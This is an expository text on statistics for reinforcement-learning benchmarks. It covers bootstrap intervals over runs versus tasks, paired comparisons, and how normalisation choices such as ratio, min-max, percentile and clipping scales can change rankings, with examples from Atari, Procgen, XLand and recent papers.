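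They recommend relying less on rankings. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks, while 35% included experiments designed to find out how an algorithm works. As an example of such an experiment, they used 100 runs per condition to measure whether different exploration methods improve a policy everywhere in a small maze or only along its usual route. On larger problems, where even a second run may be too expensive, they suggest pausing one training run, trying different exploration methods from that point, and comparing their effects.

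## Fifty-five Atari games: resampling tasks instead of runs

The stratified bootstrap keeps every game in every resample, so its intervals reflect only the randomness in training. Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the games. They did this on the longer version of the Atari benchmark, where each run lasts 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. They compared eight algorithms on 55 games. Six of the algorithms had five runs per game, M-IQN had three and DreamerV2 had 11.

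Even resampling only the runs cast doubt on some published claims. M-IQN's developers had reported a better median than Rainbow's, but the two intervals overlapped heavily. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider. The researchers attribute this to large differences in performance between games, such as those where exploration is easy and those where it is hard.

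Both intervals are computed from the same scores, but the fixed-task interval should contain the algorithm's expected average on these 55 games, while the task-sampling interval should contain its expected average over all the games that their source could supply.

The game James Bond shows how much resampling games can differ from resampling runs. DreamerV2 and M-IQN both have normalised scores above 50 on it, so it adds more than 50/55 = 0.91 to each of their mean scores. Every resample of the runs includes James Bond exactly once. A resample of 55 games leaves it out 36% of the time and includes it at least twice 26% of the time, so the mean varies widely between resamples.

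Agarwal and colleagues had only one run per game for the algorithm MuZero. Resampling the games still gives a usable interval, whereas resampling the single run of each game gives an interval of zero width.

### The variance with fixed and with sampled tasks

Suppose that every task has its own training runs, as in the Atari experiments. The score of run $j$ on task $i$ is then

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

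Here $\mu$ is the average over the whole population of tasks, $a_i$ is how far the expected score on task $i$ lies above or below it, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of one run. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ be the variance of the $a_i$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the variance of the $e_{ij}$. With $n$ tasks and $m$ runs on each, the reported mean is

$$\bar s = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i + \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}$$

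If the tasks are fixed, repeating the experiment leaves every $a_i$ as it was. Only the last term changes, and it is an average of $nm$ independent pieces of luck:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nm}$$

If the repetition also draws new tasks, the middle term changes too:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nm}$$

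For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.30 between tasks and 0.10 between runs of the same task. With 20 tasks and five runs of each, the variance of the mean score is 0.01/100 = 0.0001 if the tasks are fixed, so the standard error is 0.010. If the tasks are sampled, the variance is 0.09/20 + 0.0001 = 0.0046, so the standard error is 0.068.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, fixed tasks | Standard error, sampled tasks |
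|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.003 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.032 |

Going from five runs per task to 50 takes ten times as much training and reduces the standard error for sampled tasks only from 0.068 to 0.067. More runs can't reduce it below $0.30/\sqrt{20}$, which also rounds to 0.067. Spreading the original 100 runs over 100 tasks cuts it by more than half. If adding tasks takes no extra work, one run per task gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of runs. However, one run per task can't separate training luck from real differences between tasks, so it gives no fixed-task interval.

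If the $n$ tested tasks are drawn at random from a finite list of $N$ tasks, the task term in the variance is multiplied by $1 - n/N$. Testing 20 tasks from a list of 40 gives a standard error of 0.048 in the example. Testing the whole list removes the task term and leaves only the fixed-task variance. A fixed-task interval is therefore the right choice when only the tested tasks matter.

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-DexBench*, are explicit about which case they mean. Their benchmark has 30 tasks for simulated robot hands, such as pressing a lamp button or assembling a sandwich. They tested each policy on 100 episodes per task and describe their uncertainty estimate as conditional on the evaluated policies and task set. If $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, the standard error for $n$ tasks with $k$ episodes each is

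$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{k}}$$

The best policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 24.4% of episodes on average, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. But its success rate ranged from 0% on several tasks to 86% on one, with a standard deviation of 23 points across tasks. Treating the 30 tasks as a random sample gives a standard error of 23/√30, or about 4.2 points, which is about six times the formula's estimate.

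Neither figure accounts for variation between training seeds. Cheng and colleagues used a single training seed throughout, and their formula treats the trained policies as fixed. Retraining with another seed could change the 24.4% by more than the 0.67-point figure suggests.

### Choosing what to resample

The bootstrap for a task-sampling interval draws $n$ tasks at random with replacement and keeps all the runs of each drawn task together. It accounts for training luck without resampling runs, because the observed average on task $i$ already includes the luck of that task's runs. The variance of these averages across tasks is therefore $\sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/m$, and dividing it by $n$ gives the full variance of the overall average when tasks are sampled.

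Agarwal and colleagues resampled at both levels, which counts part of the training luck twice. If the bootstrap draws $m$ runs afresh for every drawn task, the second draw adds

$$\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nm}$$

In the example, this adds 0.00008 to the variance of 0.0046 and raises the standard error only slightly, from 0.0678 to 0.0684. The overstatement is larger when runs differ more than tasks do. If the two standard deviations are swapped, to 0.30 across runs and 0.10 across tasks, the standard error is 23% too large. It is never more than $\sqrt 2$ times the correct value, and with one run per task the second draw changes nothing.

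For a general policy, the bootstrap has to resample whole runs as well as tasks, because the differences between tasks don't reflect random variation in training that affects all of them.

A worse mistake is to pool all the scores and treat them as independent. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a network design called SimbaV2, does this in its main results table, where it computes 95% intervals "over all raw benchmark samples". In the example of 20 tasks with five runs each, the 100 pooled scores would have a variance of about 0.09 + 0.01, giving a standard error of √(0.10/100), or about 0.032. This is about three times the correct standard error if the tasks are fixed, and less than half the correct one if they are sampled. The pooled formula would be correct for 100 different tasks with one run each.

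The widths in that table are also hard to compare. SimbaV2's average over all 57 tasks has a margin of ±0.032, and the average for TD-MPC2, an earlier method, has a margin of ±0.168. Individual runs were not available for some of TD-MPC2's results, so its margin is based on task averages instead. According to a note, such margins may be inaccurate. Much of the difference may therefore come from how the margins were calculated.

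The normal-distribution formula behind the paper's "bootstrap" intervals can also make them include impossible returns. One interval in the appendix runs from 904 to 1,030 on a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 1,000.

### Comparing two policies on the same tasks

It may still be possible to compare algorithms when resampling the Atari games gives them wide, heavily overlapping intervals, because all the algorithms played the same games. If a game is hard for both of two algorithms, drawing it lowers both averages and has little effect on the difference between them.

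To use this, subtract first. Let $d_i$ be policy A's average on task $i$ minus policy B's, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their expected scores across tasks. If both have the same standard deviations as before, the variance of the mean difference is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{task}}(1-\rho)}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nm}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, 20 tasks and five runs, this variance is 0.0009 + 0.0002, for a standard error of 0.033. If A and B had played separate sets of 20 tasks, the standard error would be 0.096. Separate sets would need more than eight times as many tasks to match the precision of the paired design. To preserve the pairing, the bootstrap must take both policies' scores on each task it draws.

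Pairing also makes extra runs somewhat more useful, because training luck accounts for 18% of the variance of the paired difference in the example, compared with 2% of the variance of a single policy's mean.

Real results often have a lower correlation. In the robot-hand benchmark, $\pi_{0.5}$ leads a method called DP-C by 3.7 points, with mean success rates of 24.4% and 20.8%. The standard error of that lead can be worked out in three ways from the published success rates:

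| Calculation | Standard error of the 3.7-point lead |
|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | 0.9 |
| Sampled tasks, paired | 3.0 |
| Sampled tasks, pairing ignored | 6.3 |

The lead is more than four standard errors for a claim about these two trained policies on these 30 tasks, but only 1.2 standard errors, even with pairing, for a claim that extends to new tasks of the same general kind.

This is because $\pi_{0.5}$'s lead comes entirely from five tasks that require the robot to open something, such as a cabinet or a microwave, and move an object in or out. On these, $\pi_{0.5}$ leads by 22 points on average. On the other 25 tasks combined, DP-C has one more success than $\pi_{0.5}$ in 2,500 attempts each. Whether $\pi_{0.5}$ would win on a new set of tasks therefore depends largely on how many of them involve opening things. The five tasks are also related to one another, so even the standard error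 of 3.0 is probably too small.

### Intervals from few tasks

A task-sampling interval tends to be too narrow when there are few tasks. The bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, just as it is with few runs. Averages from a few tasks also give only a rough estimate of how much tasks differ, and the percentile bootstrap doesn't widen the interval to account for the error in that estimate.

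A rough estimate mattered less when resampling runs, because 26 games together gave a fairly reliable figure for run variance. When resampling tasks, we have only one set of $n$ task averages to estimate from. For roughly bell-shaped task averages, comparing the percentile interval with Student's t gives the following approximate figures.

| Tasks | Coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval | Widening needed |
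|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 58% |
| 9 | 90% | 25% |
| 20 | 93% | 10% |
| 55 | 94% | 3% |

The simplest remedy is to compute one difference per task and a Student's t interval from those $n$ differences. This does not help with extreme skew like that seen with James Bond.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) provides a test case with nine tasks, made up of three datasets for each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). Its offline learning method trains a chain of policies, each held close to the one before it, so that the last can move away from the recorded behavior in several small steps.

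For each task, they averaged the scores from four training seeds over a range of settings, then subtracted the average for a chain of three policies from the average for a chain of four. They resampled the nine differences 100,000 times. The longer chain scored 8.3 points higher on average, with a confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.3.

This procedure is sound because it pairs the methods by task and each difference includes the random variation from training. Widening the interval by 25% to allow for having only nine tasks gives roughly 1.6 to 15.8, which still excludes zero. However, Choi and colleagues chose the range of settings after seeing the results.

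A bigger complication, which Choi and colleagues point out, is that the nine datasets share only three dynamics families. Three datasets from the same robot are probably less informative than datasets from three separate robots. They also ran a check that treats the robots as the units, picking each method's best setting on two robots and testing it on the third. The chain of four scored 17.1 points higher than an established single-policy method on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah. The Student's t interval from those three differences is about 3.7 ± 32, which gives almost no indication of the result on a fourth robot.

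Even an accurate task-sampling interval is for the average over many tasks, and the result on a single new task can fall well outside it. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues compared keeping each policy close to the previous one with keeping every later policy close to the first. The average difference was −0.7 points, with an interval of −10.6 to 8.1, but the differences on individual tasks ranged from −32.8 to +24.9.

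### Whether a hand-picked benchmark is a sample of anything

All the calculations for sampled tasks assume that the tasks were drawn at random from a larger set, but designers usually pick benchmark tasks because they are interesting, familiar or easy to simulate. Atari is a partial exception, because the 50 test games in the 2012 paper that introduced the benchmark were drawn at random from 123 eligible titles. But a random draw represents only the list it came from, and few people want to know an algorithm's average score on Atari games for its own sake.

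Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested how well results carry over between two tasks that look nearly identical. OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control, two widely used suites that run on the same physics simulator, each include a one-legged robot called Hopper that has to hop forward. In Gym, the robot earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and the episode ends if it falls over. The DeepMind version gives the robot an extra joint and keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1. Its episodes continue to the time limit, so a robot that falls over earns nothing until it gets up.

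With 30 seeds per experiment, SAC, a standard algorithm, learned the Gym version of Hopper but struggled with the DeepMind one. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, did at least as well as SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the DeepMind version, so both the scores and the ranking changed. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the Hopper variants "do not even seem to be representative of each other".

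They suspected that the rule ending an episode after a fall caused the gap, so they also ran Gym's Hopper without it. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before, so the rule explains only part of the gap. The rule mattered more for DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn behaviors that are easy to tell apart. DIAYN learned a variety of moving skills in Gym, but in the DeepMind version, where falling over has no consequence, it mostly learned to lie still in different poses.

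The study of this one robot shows that a ranking can fail to carry over between very similar tasks, but it can't show how often that happens. Voelcker and colleagues deliberately chose algorithms whose developers had published results on Gym, and they kept the original settings, though MBPO and ALM still did poorly after moderate tuning. TD-MPC2, a different algorithm that learns a model, does well on the DeepMind Hopper. Rankings also carry over in some other settings, and Voelcker and colleagues cite the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet as an example.

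Still, the choice of algorithms resembles ordinary practice. Developers tune their methods on a suite and report results on the same suite, so the tested tasks are not a random sample for those methods. Resampling Gym's robots would not reveal this, because every resample would contain only Gym tasks. A task-sampling interval for a hand-picked suite can therefore be too narrow as a guide to other suites, even though it is much wider than a fixed-task interval.

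This is a good argument for fixed-task intervals, which require no imaginary population of tasks. Anyone with enough computing power can train the same algorithms on the same games again and count how often the intervals contain the right value, as Agarwal and colleagues did for DER. Nobody can run that check on a task-sampling interval if there is no procedure for drawing new tasks. Researchers also need a fixed-task interval to judge whether a published improvement on a particular benchmark was luck. But they need further evidence to conclude that an algorithm that is better on 30 particular tasks is better in general.

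Resampling the tasks is worthwhile even then, because it tests how much a result depends on a few of them. Agarwal and colleagues describe it partly as a way to show how sensitive the overall score is to a given task. For a hand-picked suite, a fixed-task interval for the main comparison and a list of the paired difference on each task would give readers most of what they need. The list would have shown that $\pi_{0.5}$ owes its lead to the tasks that involve opening things.

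Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to justify their choice of benchmark. They suggest grouping tasks by measurable properties, such as how hard exploration is, instead of by labels like "legged robot". This would give some reason to expect a result to hold on tasks outside the suite. Tasks from a generator are easier to justify, because the generator defines the population and can supply new tasks for checking the interval.

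## Procgen: the same results on different reference scales

Tasks from a generator still need a common scale before anyone can average their returns. Researchers use Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with generated levels, to test how well policies generalise. Agarwal and colleagues plotted existing Procgen results for six algorithms, with ten runs per game, on two scales.

Most new methods on Procgen modify PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm, so papers tended to report each method's score divided by PPO's score on the same game. The alternative is a min-max scale, which sets the estimated minimum and maximum returns on each game to 0 and 1.

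On the PPO scale, the scores had a long upper tail, and the mean depended heavily on a few games. This can happen because dividing by PPO's score gives the most weight to the games on which PPO does worst. Suppose the lowest return on game $i$ is 0, and let $s_i$ and $p_i$ be the min-max scores of a new method and of PPO. The new method's score on the PPO scale is then $s_i/p_i$, so each game's min-max score gets a weight of $1/p_i$.

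For example, PPO might have a min-max normalized score of 0.05 on one game where a new method has 0.25, a ratio of 5. If the two methods tie on the other 15 games, the mean ratio is 20/16 = 1.25, which looks like a 25% improvement across the suite. The mean min-max score rises by only 0.0125.

No score on the min-max scale exceeds 1, so a single game can contribute at most 1/16 to the mean. On the PPO scale, the optimality gap is small for every method, because they all outperform PPO. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the min-max scale, partly because it allows comparisons with methods that don't build on PPO.

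The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a random game. It is the same on both scales because it only compares scores within a game, and rescaling a game doesn't change which score is higher. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it for pairs of methods where one's developers had claimed it beat the other. UCB-DrAC, a claimed winner, had only a 40% to 50% probability of improving on PLR, so it was, if anything, slightly more likely to lose. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of only 50% to 70%.

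Atari researchers face a similar choice. The usual scale sets an average human's score to 1, but some researchers use the human world record instead. If $r$, $h$ and $w$ are the random, average human and record scores on a game, then

$$\text{record-normalised score} = \text{human-normalised score}\times\frac{h-r}{w-r}$$

The multiplier differs by game, so switching scales changes the weights. Suppose the gap between random play and the record is 100 times the gap between random play and the average human on one game, and twice that gap on another. An agent halfway from random play to the record on both games has human-normalised scores of 50 and 1.

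Agarwal and colleagues also plotted Atari results on the record scale, but kept the human scale for their main results. The agents played for 30 minutes at a time, whereas people set the records over many hours, so a low record-normalised score could partly reflect a shorter game.

### Dividing by a competitor's score

Using one competitor as the reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose policy X returns 10 and 1 on two tasks, and policy Y returns 4 on both.

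| Scale | X | Mean of X | Y | Mean of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 10, 1 | 5.5 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Divided by X's returns | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.4, 4 | 2.2 |
| Divided by Y's returns | 2.5, 0.25 | 1.375 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Whichever of X and Y is the denominator has the lower mean, because taking the mean of ratios favours the policy in the numerator. If $\rho_i$ is the ratio of one policy's positive return to the other's on task $i$, the mean of the $\rho_i$ times the mean of the $1/\rho_i$ is always at least 1. Each policy can therefore have a mean ratio above 1 relative to the other, but the two means can't both be below 1. For example, if a method doubles PPO's score on half the games and halves it on the rest, its mean ratio to PPO is 1.25, and PPO's mean ratio to the method is also 1.25.

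In their 2020 critique of such ratios, Jordan and colleagues trace the problem to a 1986 article by Fleming and Wallace on how to summarise benchmark results. The geometric mean avoids it. This is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores, and for any positive reference returns $c_i$,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{G_i}{c_i}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_i G_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i c_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

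The denominator on the right is the same for every policy, so it can't affect the ranking. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, for X and 4 for Y. Y is ahead by a factor of 1.26 whichever returns are used as the reference.

The geometric mean only works if every return is positive. A single return of zero makes it zero, however well the policy does on the other tasks. Negative returns can make it undefined or cause it to increase as performance gets worse. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) uses three tasks with expert returns of 36.12, −28.46 and −1.75. The cube root of their product is 12.2. Improving the second return from −28.46 to −10 would lower it to 8.6.

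Adding a constant to make all the returns positive doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on the constant. If we add 10 to every return in the example, X has 20 and 11 and Y has 14 and 14. The geometric means become 14.8 and 14.0, so X is now ahead. Jordan and colleagues add that the geometric mean doesn't fix the other faults of ratios, such as treating every gain of a given size as equally difficult.

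### Scales that depend on who enters

Some leaderboards set the best entrant's score on each task to 1 and the worst entrant's to 0. This requires no outside reference, but a new entrant can change everyone's scores. Suppose X and Y compete against a third policy, Z, that returns 0 on both tasks. A fourth policy, W, then enters and returns 0 on the first task and −20 on the second.

| Entrants | Scores of X | Mean of X | Scores of Y | Mean of Y |
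|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 1, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.4, 1 | 0.70 |
| X, Y, Z, W | 1, 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.4, 1 | 0.70 |

W's very poor result widens the range on the second task from 4 to 24, so X's normalized deficit there shrinks and X overtakes Y. Jordan and colleagues give the example of adding an algorithm that always chooses the same action, which brings every other algorithm's score close to 1 and makes the environment look easy.

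Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, uses such a scale for ten language models that build prediction models in four data-science competitions, each with three time limits. In one competition, under the longest time limit, the best model scored 0.928 on the accuracy measure and another scored 0.813. Because the lowest result was 0.813 or less, a model at 0.920 gets a normalised score of at least 0.93. If the lowest result had been 0.915, the same model would get only 0.38. Pinchuk notes that the scores depend on the observed range of models.

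A bootstrap over runs can account for some of this uncertainty if it recalculates the best and worst entrants in every resample, but it can't account for entrants that nobody has tested yet.

### Percentiles, adversarial weights and their cost

Jordan and colleagues wanted to know which algorithms perform well in many environments with little or no tuning. They also wanted a score that would not favour an algorithm merely because it suited a particular normalisation or an over-represented type of environment.

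They find min-max scaling unsatisfactory even when the true limits are known. In one of their example environments, returns range from −100 to 10 and a random policy gets about 0, which is 0.91 on a min-max scale. In another, returns range from 10 to 1,000 and a random policy gets about 20, which is 0.01. Setting the random policy's score to 0 in both environments would fix this mismatch, but any linear scale would still treat an improvement from 0.80 to 0.89 as equal to one from 0.90 to 0.99, even if the second is much harder to achieve.

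Their alternative is the performance percentile, the share of a reference algorithm's runs that scored no higher than a given return. If 70 of 100 reference runs scored 50 or less, a return of 50 has a percentile of 0.70. Every algorithm in the comparison serves as a reference for the others.

An algorithm's average percentile against one reference is the probability that a run of the algorithm scores at least as high as a run of the reference. Apart from ties, this is the probability of improvement, so it does not depend on the size of a win either. Jordan and colleagues criticise another normalisation because an algorithm that always scores 1.00 beats one that always scores 0.99 with probability 1, even though the difference is tiny. Their own percentile would also be 1 in that case.

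They set the weights with an imaginary game between two players. One player picks an algorithm and tries to get a high percentile, while the opponent picks an environment and a reference algorithm to make the percentile low. The opponent's long-run mix of choices supplies the weights $q_{jk}$, so the score of algorithm $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_j\sum_k q_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_{kj}(X_{ij})\big]$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the return of a run of algorithm $i$ in environment $j$, and $F_{kj}$ converts it to a percentile of algorithm $k$ there. The opponent has little reason to pick a reference that everyone beats, so a terrible newcomer should have little effect. A strong newcomer can still change the scores, because it offers the opponent a harder reference.

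The percentiles and the weights both come from a limited number of runs, so both are uncertain. Jordan and colleagues carry this uncertainty through to the final scores with a method they call performance bound propagation:

1. Put a confidence band around each algorithm's distribution of returns in each environment.
2. Find the lowest and highest average percentiles that are consistent with those bands.
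3. Work out which weights are possible given those percentiles.
4. Report the lowest and highest final score each algorithm could have.

They prove that all the resulting intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time, for any shape of bounded returns. The guarantee makes the intervals very wide. For $T$ runs, with an allowed error rate of $\delta'$ per band, the band in step 1 extends

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2T}}$$

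above and below the observed distribution. Their main experiment had 11 algorithms and 15 environments, so $\delta'$ was 0.05/165. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is then 0.66 for ten runs, 0.21 for 100 and 0.02 for 10,000.

They used 10,000 runs for each combination, or 1.65 million in total, which was feasible because the environments were small and fast. But the intervals only separated the top two algorithms, which scored 0.46 and 0.44, from the other nine, the best of which scored 0.16. To see whether intervals that took less computation would suffice, they repeated a smaller comparison of four algorithms 1,000 times. They tried the guaranteed method, a version based on Student's t-distribution, and the percentile bootstrap, all with a target failure rate of 5%.

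| Runs per combination | Guaranteed: failures | Guaranteed: differences found | Student's t: failures | Student's t: differences found | Bootstrap: failures | Bootstrap: differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11.2% | 11% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 8.4% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 5.7% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 33% | 0.3% | 83% | 6.9% | 83% |

Two of the four algorithms performed similarly, so Jordan and colleagues regard 83% as the largest share of differences a method could be expected to find. They recommend the Student's t version with 1,000 to 10,000 runs. With 100 runs, though, the bootstrap found most of the differences and failed only somewhat more often than it should, so it may be a better choice for researchers who can't do more runs.

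Unlike most benchmarks, the procedure also measures how well algorithms perform without tuning. Jordan and colleagues drew each algorithm's settings at random from fixed ranges, so an algorithm that needs careful tuning gets a low score. PPO had the lowest estimated score of the 11 algorithms, although its interval overlapped with those of eight others. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to measure performance after tuning.

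### Clipping scores to the interval from 0 to 1

Another way to stop one task from dominating is to replace scores below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* does this for five robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1, and then multiplies the result by 1,000. A score of 0 is meant to indicate performance no better than chance.

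Clipping can also change a ranking. A policy that scores 1.5 and 0.5 on two tasks has a mean of 1.0, ahead of a policy that scores 0.8 on both. After clipping, the first policy's mean falls to 0.75, behind the second. This is reasonable if outperforming the expert has no value, but the expert reference is often just the best policy available. Clipping at 0 also hides the difference between a useless policy and a harmful one.

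Clipping each run's score before averaging can bias the mean downward. Suppose a policy matches the expert on average, with half its runs scoring 0.8 and half 1.2. Clipping each run at 1 gives a mean of 0.9, while clipping the average leaves it at 1. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation* clips the average return, which avoids most of this bias.

If every resampled average on a task is above 1, clipping sets them all to 1, so the confidence interval has zero width even though the policy's performance may still be quite uncertain.

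### How multi-task papers choose reference points in 2026

When unclipped scores are averaged, a task's two reference points affect the ranking only through the distance between them. In the multi-agent study with negative expert returns, this distance is 50.68 on the Spread task and 11.51 on the Adversary task, so one extra point of raw return counts 4.4 times as much on Adversary. This weighting comes from how far the chosen expert scored above random play on each task, and nothing in the tasks requires it.

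Many papers borrow their reference points from earlier work. *ANO* (2026) uses human Atari scores from 2015 for most games. For three others, it uses human scores from a 2020 paper, which are the round numbers 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000. On its simulated robot tasks, the "expert" is TD3, another learning algorithm, and the TD3 and random scores come from two different papers. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also borrows its "optimal" scores, including 3,226 for the Hopper robot and 800, 1,200 and 2,000 for tasks from HumanoidBench, a suite for a simulated humanoid. In *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control*, a score of 1 on the same suite is only the success threshold, which agents can exceed, so a score of 1 does not always mean optimal performance.

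Reference points can also come from recorded data. For three simulated robots, *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest return in its expert dataset as the upper reference and the lowest return in its poorest dataset as the lower one. The upper reference comes from a single best episode, but a new policy's score is an average over episodes, so a policy as good as the expert would usually score below 1.

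Calculated limits don't depend on someone else's policy. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses optimal references that reflect each environment's layout and dynamics. It aims for 40,000 episodes when estimating the random reference, enough to make the sampling error small. An error in a reference affects every method's score on that task, and more runs of the new method don't reduce it. When the experimenters multiply the rewards by a constant, they multiply both references by it too, so the normalised scores stay comparable.

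*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) sets 0 at the return of an existing expert controller and 1 at the highest possible reward per step times the episode length. That upper limit may not be achievable, and when the expert is close to it, small differences in return produce large differences in score. On a task with a limit of 500, earning 50 points less than the expert gives a score of −1 if the expert earns 450, but −0.2 if the expert earns 250.

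Some reference points appear to be set by hand. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) lists random-policy returns of −512 and −768 for two tasks with 256-step episodes. These are exactly −2 and −3 per step, which suggests that someone calculated or rounded them. The upper reference for the second task is 640, so if a random policy actually returned −600 there, it would score 0.12 instead of 0.

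Hand-set values can affect training as well as reporting. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) describes training one policy on many tasks, with the most practice on those where its return is furthest below a reference. On a suite of robot-arm tasks, the reference starts at 5,000, the highest reward per step times the length of the longest episode. If a task's reference is too low, the task looks nearly solved and gets too little practice.

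One rival method in Corrado and colleagues' experiments needs two thresholds for each task, one to decide that the task is unsolvable for now and one to decide that it is solved. These range from 60 and 90 for a simulated swimmer to 2,000 and 5,000 for a humanoid. They chose the "solved" thresholds after looking at their own method's training curves, so that the rival method would perform as well as possible. Someone starting on new tasks would not have these curves.

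## XLand: scoring sampled tasks whose maximum reward is unknown

Researchers who use Atari or Procgen can look up reference scores for every game. DeepMind's XLand generates new 3D worlds and games, so a new task has no reference score. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) therefore had to estimate the best achievable return on each task from the returns of their trained agents.

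An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. A player earns a reward of 1 on each step when its goal holds, so its undiscounted return is the number of those steps. A player that starts next to the sphere can earn almost 900. If the sphere is a minute's walk away, a perfect player earns only about 450, so a return of 400 is close to perfect on this task but poor on the first.

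Stooke and colleagues rejected a raw average because tasks with large maximum returns would dominate it. They also rejected an average of normalised scores, which can hide complete failure on a small share of the tasks. The worst score over all tasks would reveal such failures, but a single impossible task would keep it at zero even if the agent improved on every other task.

### Normalising by a mixture of trained agents

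Their method takes five steps:

1. For each goal, measure how much each trained agent earns with different co-players.
2. Find the mixture of agents whose return is highest against the least favourable co-players. A mixture picks one agent at random for each episode, with fixed probabilities.
3. Divide the evaluated agent's own return against its least favourable co-players by the mixture's return.
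4. Sort the resulting scores from lowest to highest.
5. Report the percentiles from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers.

In symbols, the reference for goal $g$ is

$$\text{norm}(g)=\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(p,q)\big]$$

where $p$ is a mixture of agents, $q$ is a mixture of co-players and their goals, and $R$ is the return. Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its mixture alone. An invented example with two agents and two co-players shows why a mixture can beat every single agent.

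| | Return with co-player C | Return with co-player D | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent Q | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| P 25% of the time, Q 75% | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The reference is 250, so agent Q scores 200/250 = 0.80.

Stooke and colleagues call one agent better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. If their percentile curves cross, neither agent counts as better.

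The test set pairs each of 1,678 world-game combinations with seven co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. The seven tasks that share a world and game form a cluster, so a task-sampling interval should resample the 1,678 combinations and keep each cluster intact. Stooke and colleagues spread the test games evenly over levels of competitiveness and complexity. The percentiles therefore describe this designed mix and might differ for tasks drawn at random from everything XLand can generate.

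### What the percentiles show and omit

Training proceeded in five generations, with each new generation learning partly from the best agent of the previous one. These are the test results for the best agents of the second and fifth generations:

| Agent | Tasks with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Fifth generation | 95% | 82% | 112% |

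Stooke and colleagues use "participation" to mean the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. It detects complete failure but reveals very little about skill, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough for a task to count.

The 10th percentile of 82% means that the final agent scored at least 82% of the reference on nine tasks out of ten. It does not measure how badly the agent did on the remaining tenth. The median of 112% means that the agent beat the reference by at least 12% on half the tasks, so the reference was well below the true maximum on many tasks. Because the reference reflects what earlier agents could do, a score of 82% may be a much smaller percentage of the true maximum.

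Stopping at the median percentile favours agents that can handle many tasks. An agent that plays 49% of the tasks perfectly and earns nothing on the others scores zero at all 51 percentiles, the same as an agent that never earns anything. This suits the stated aim of general capability, but it would be a poor summary for someone who can choose which tasks to give the agent.

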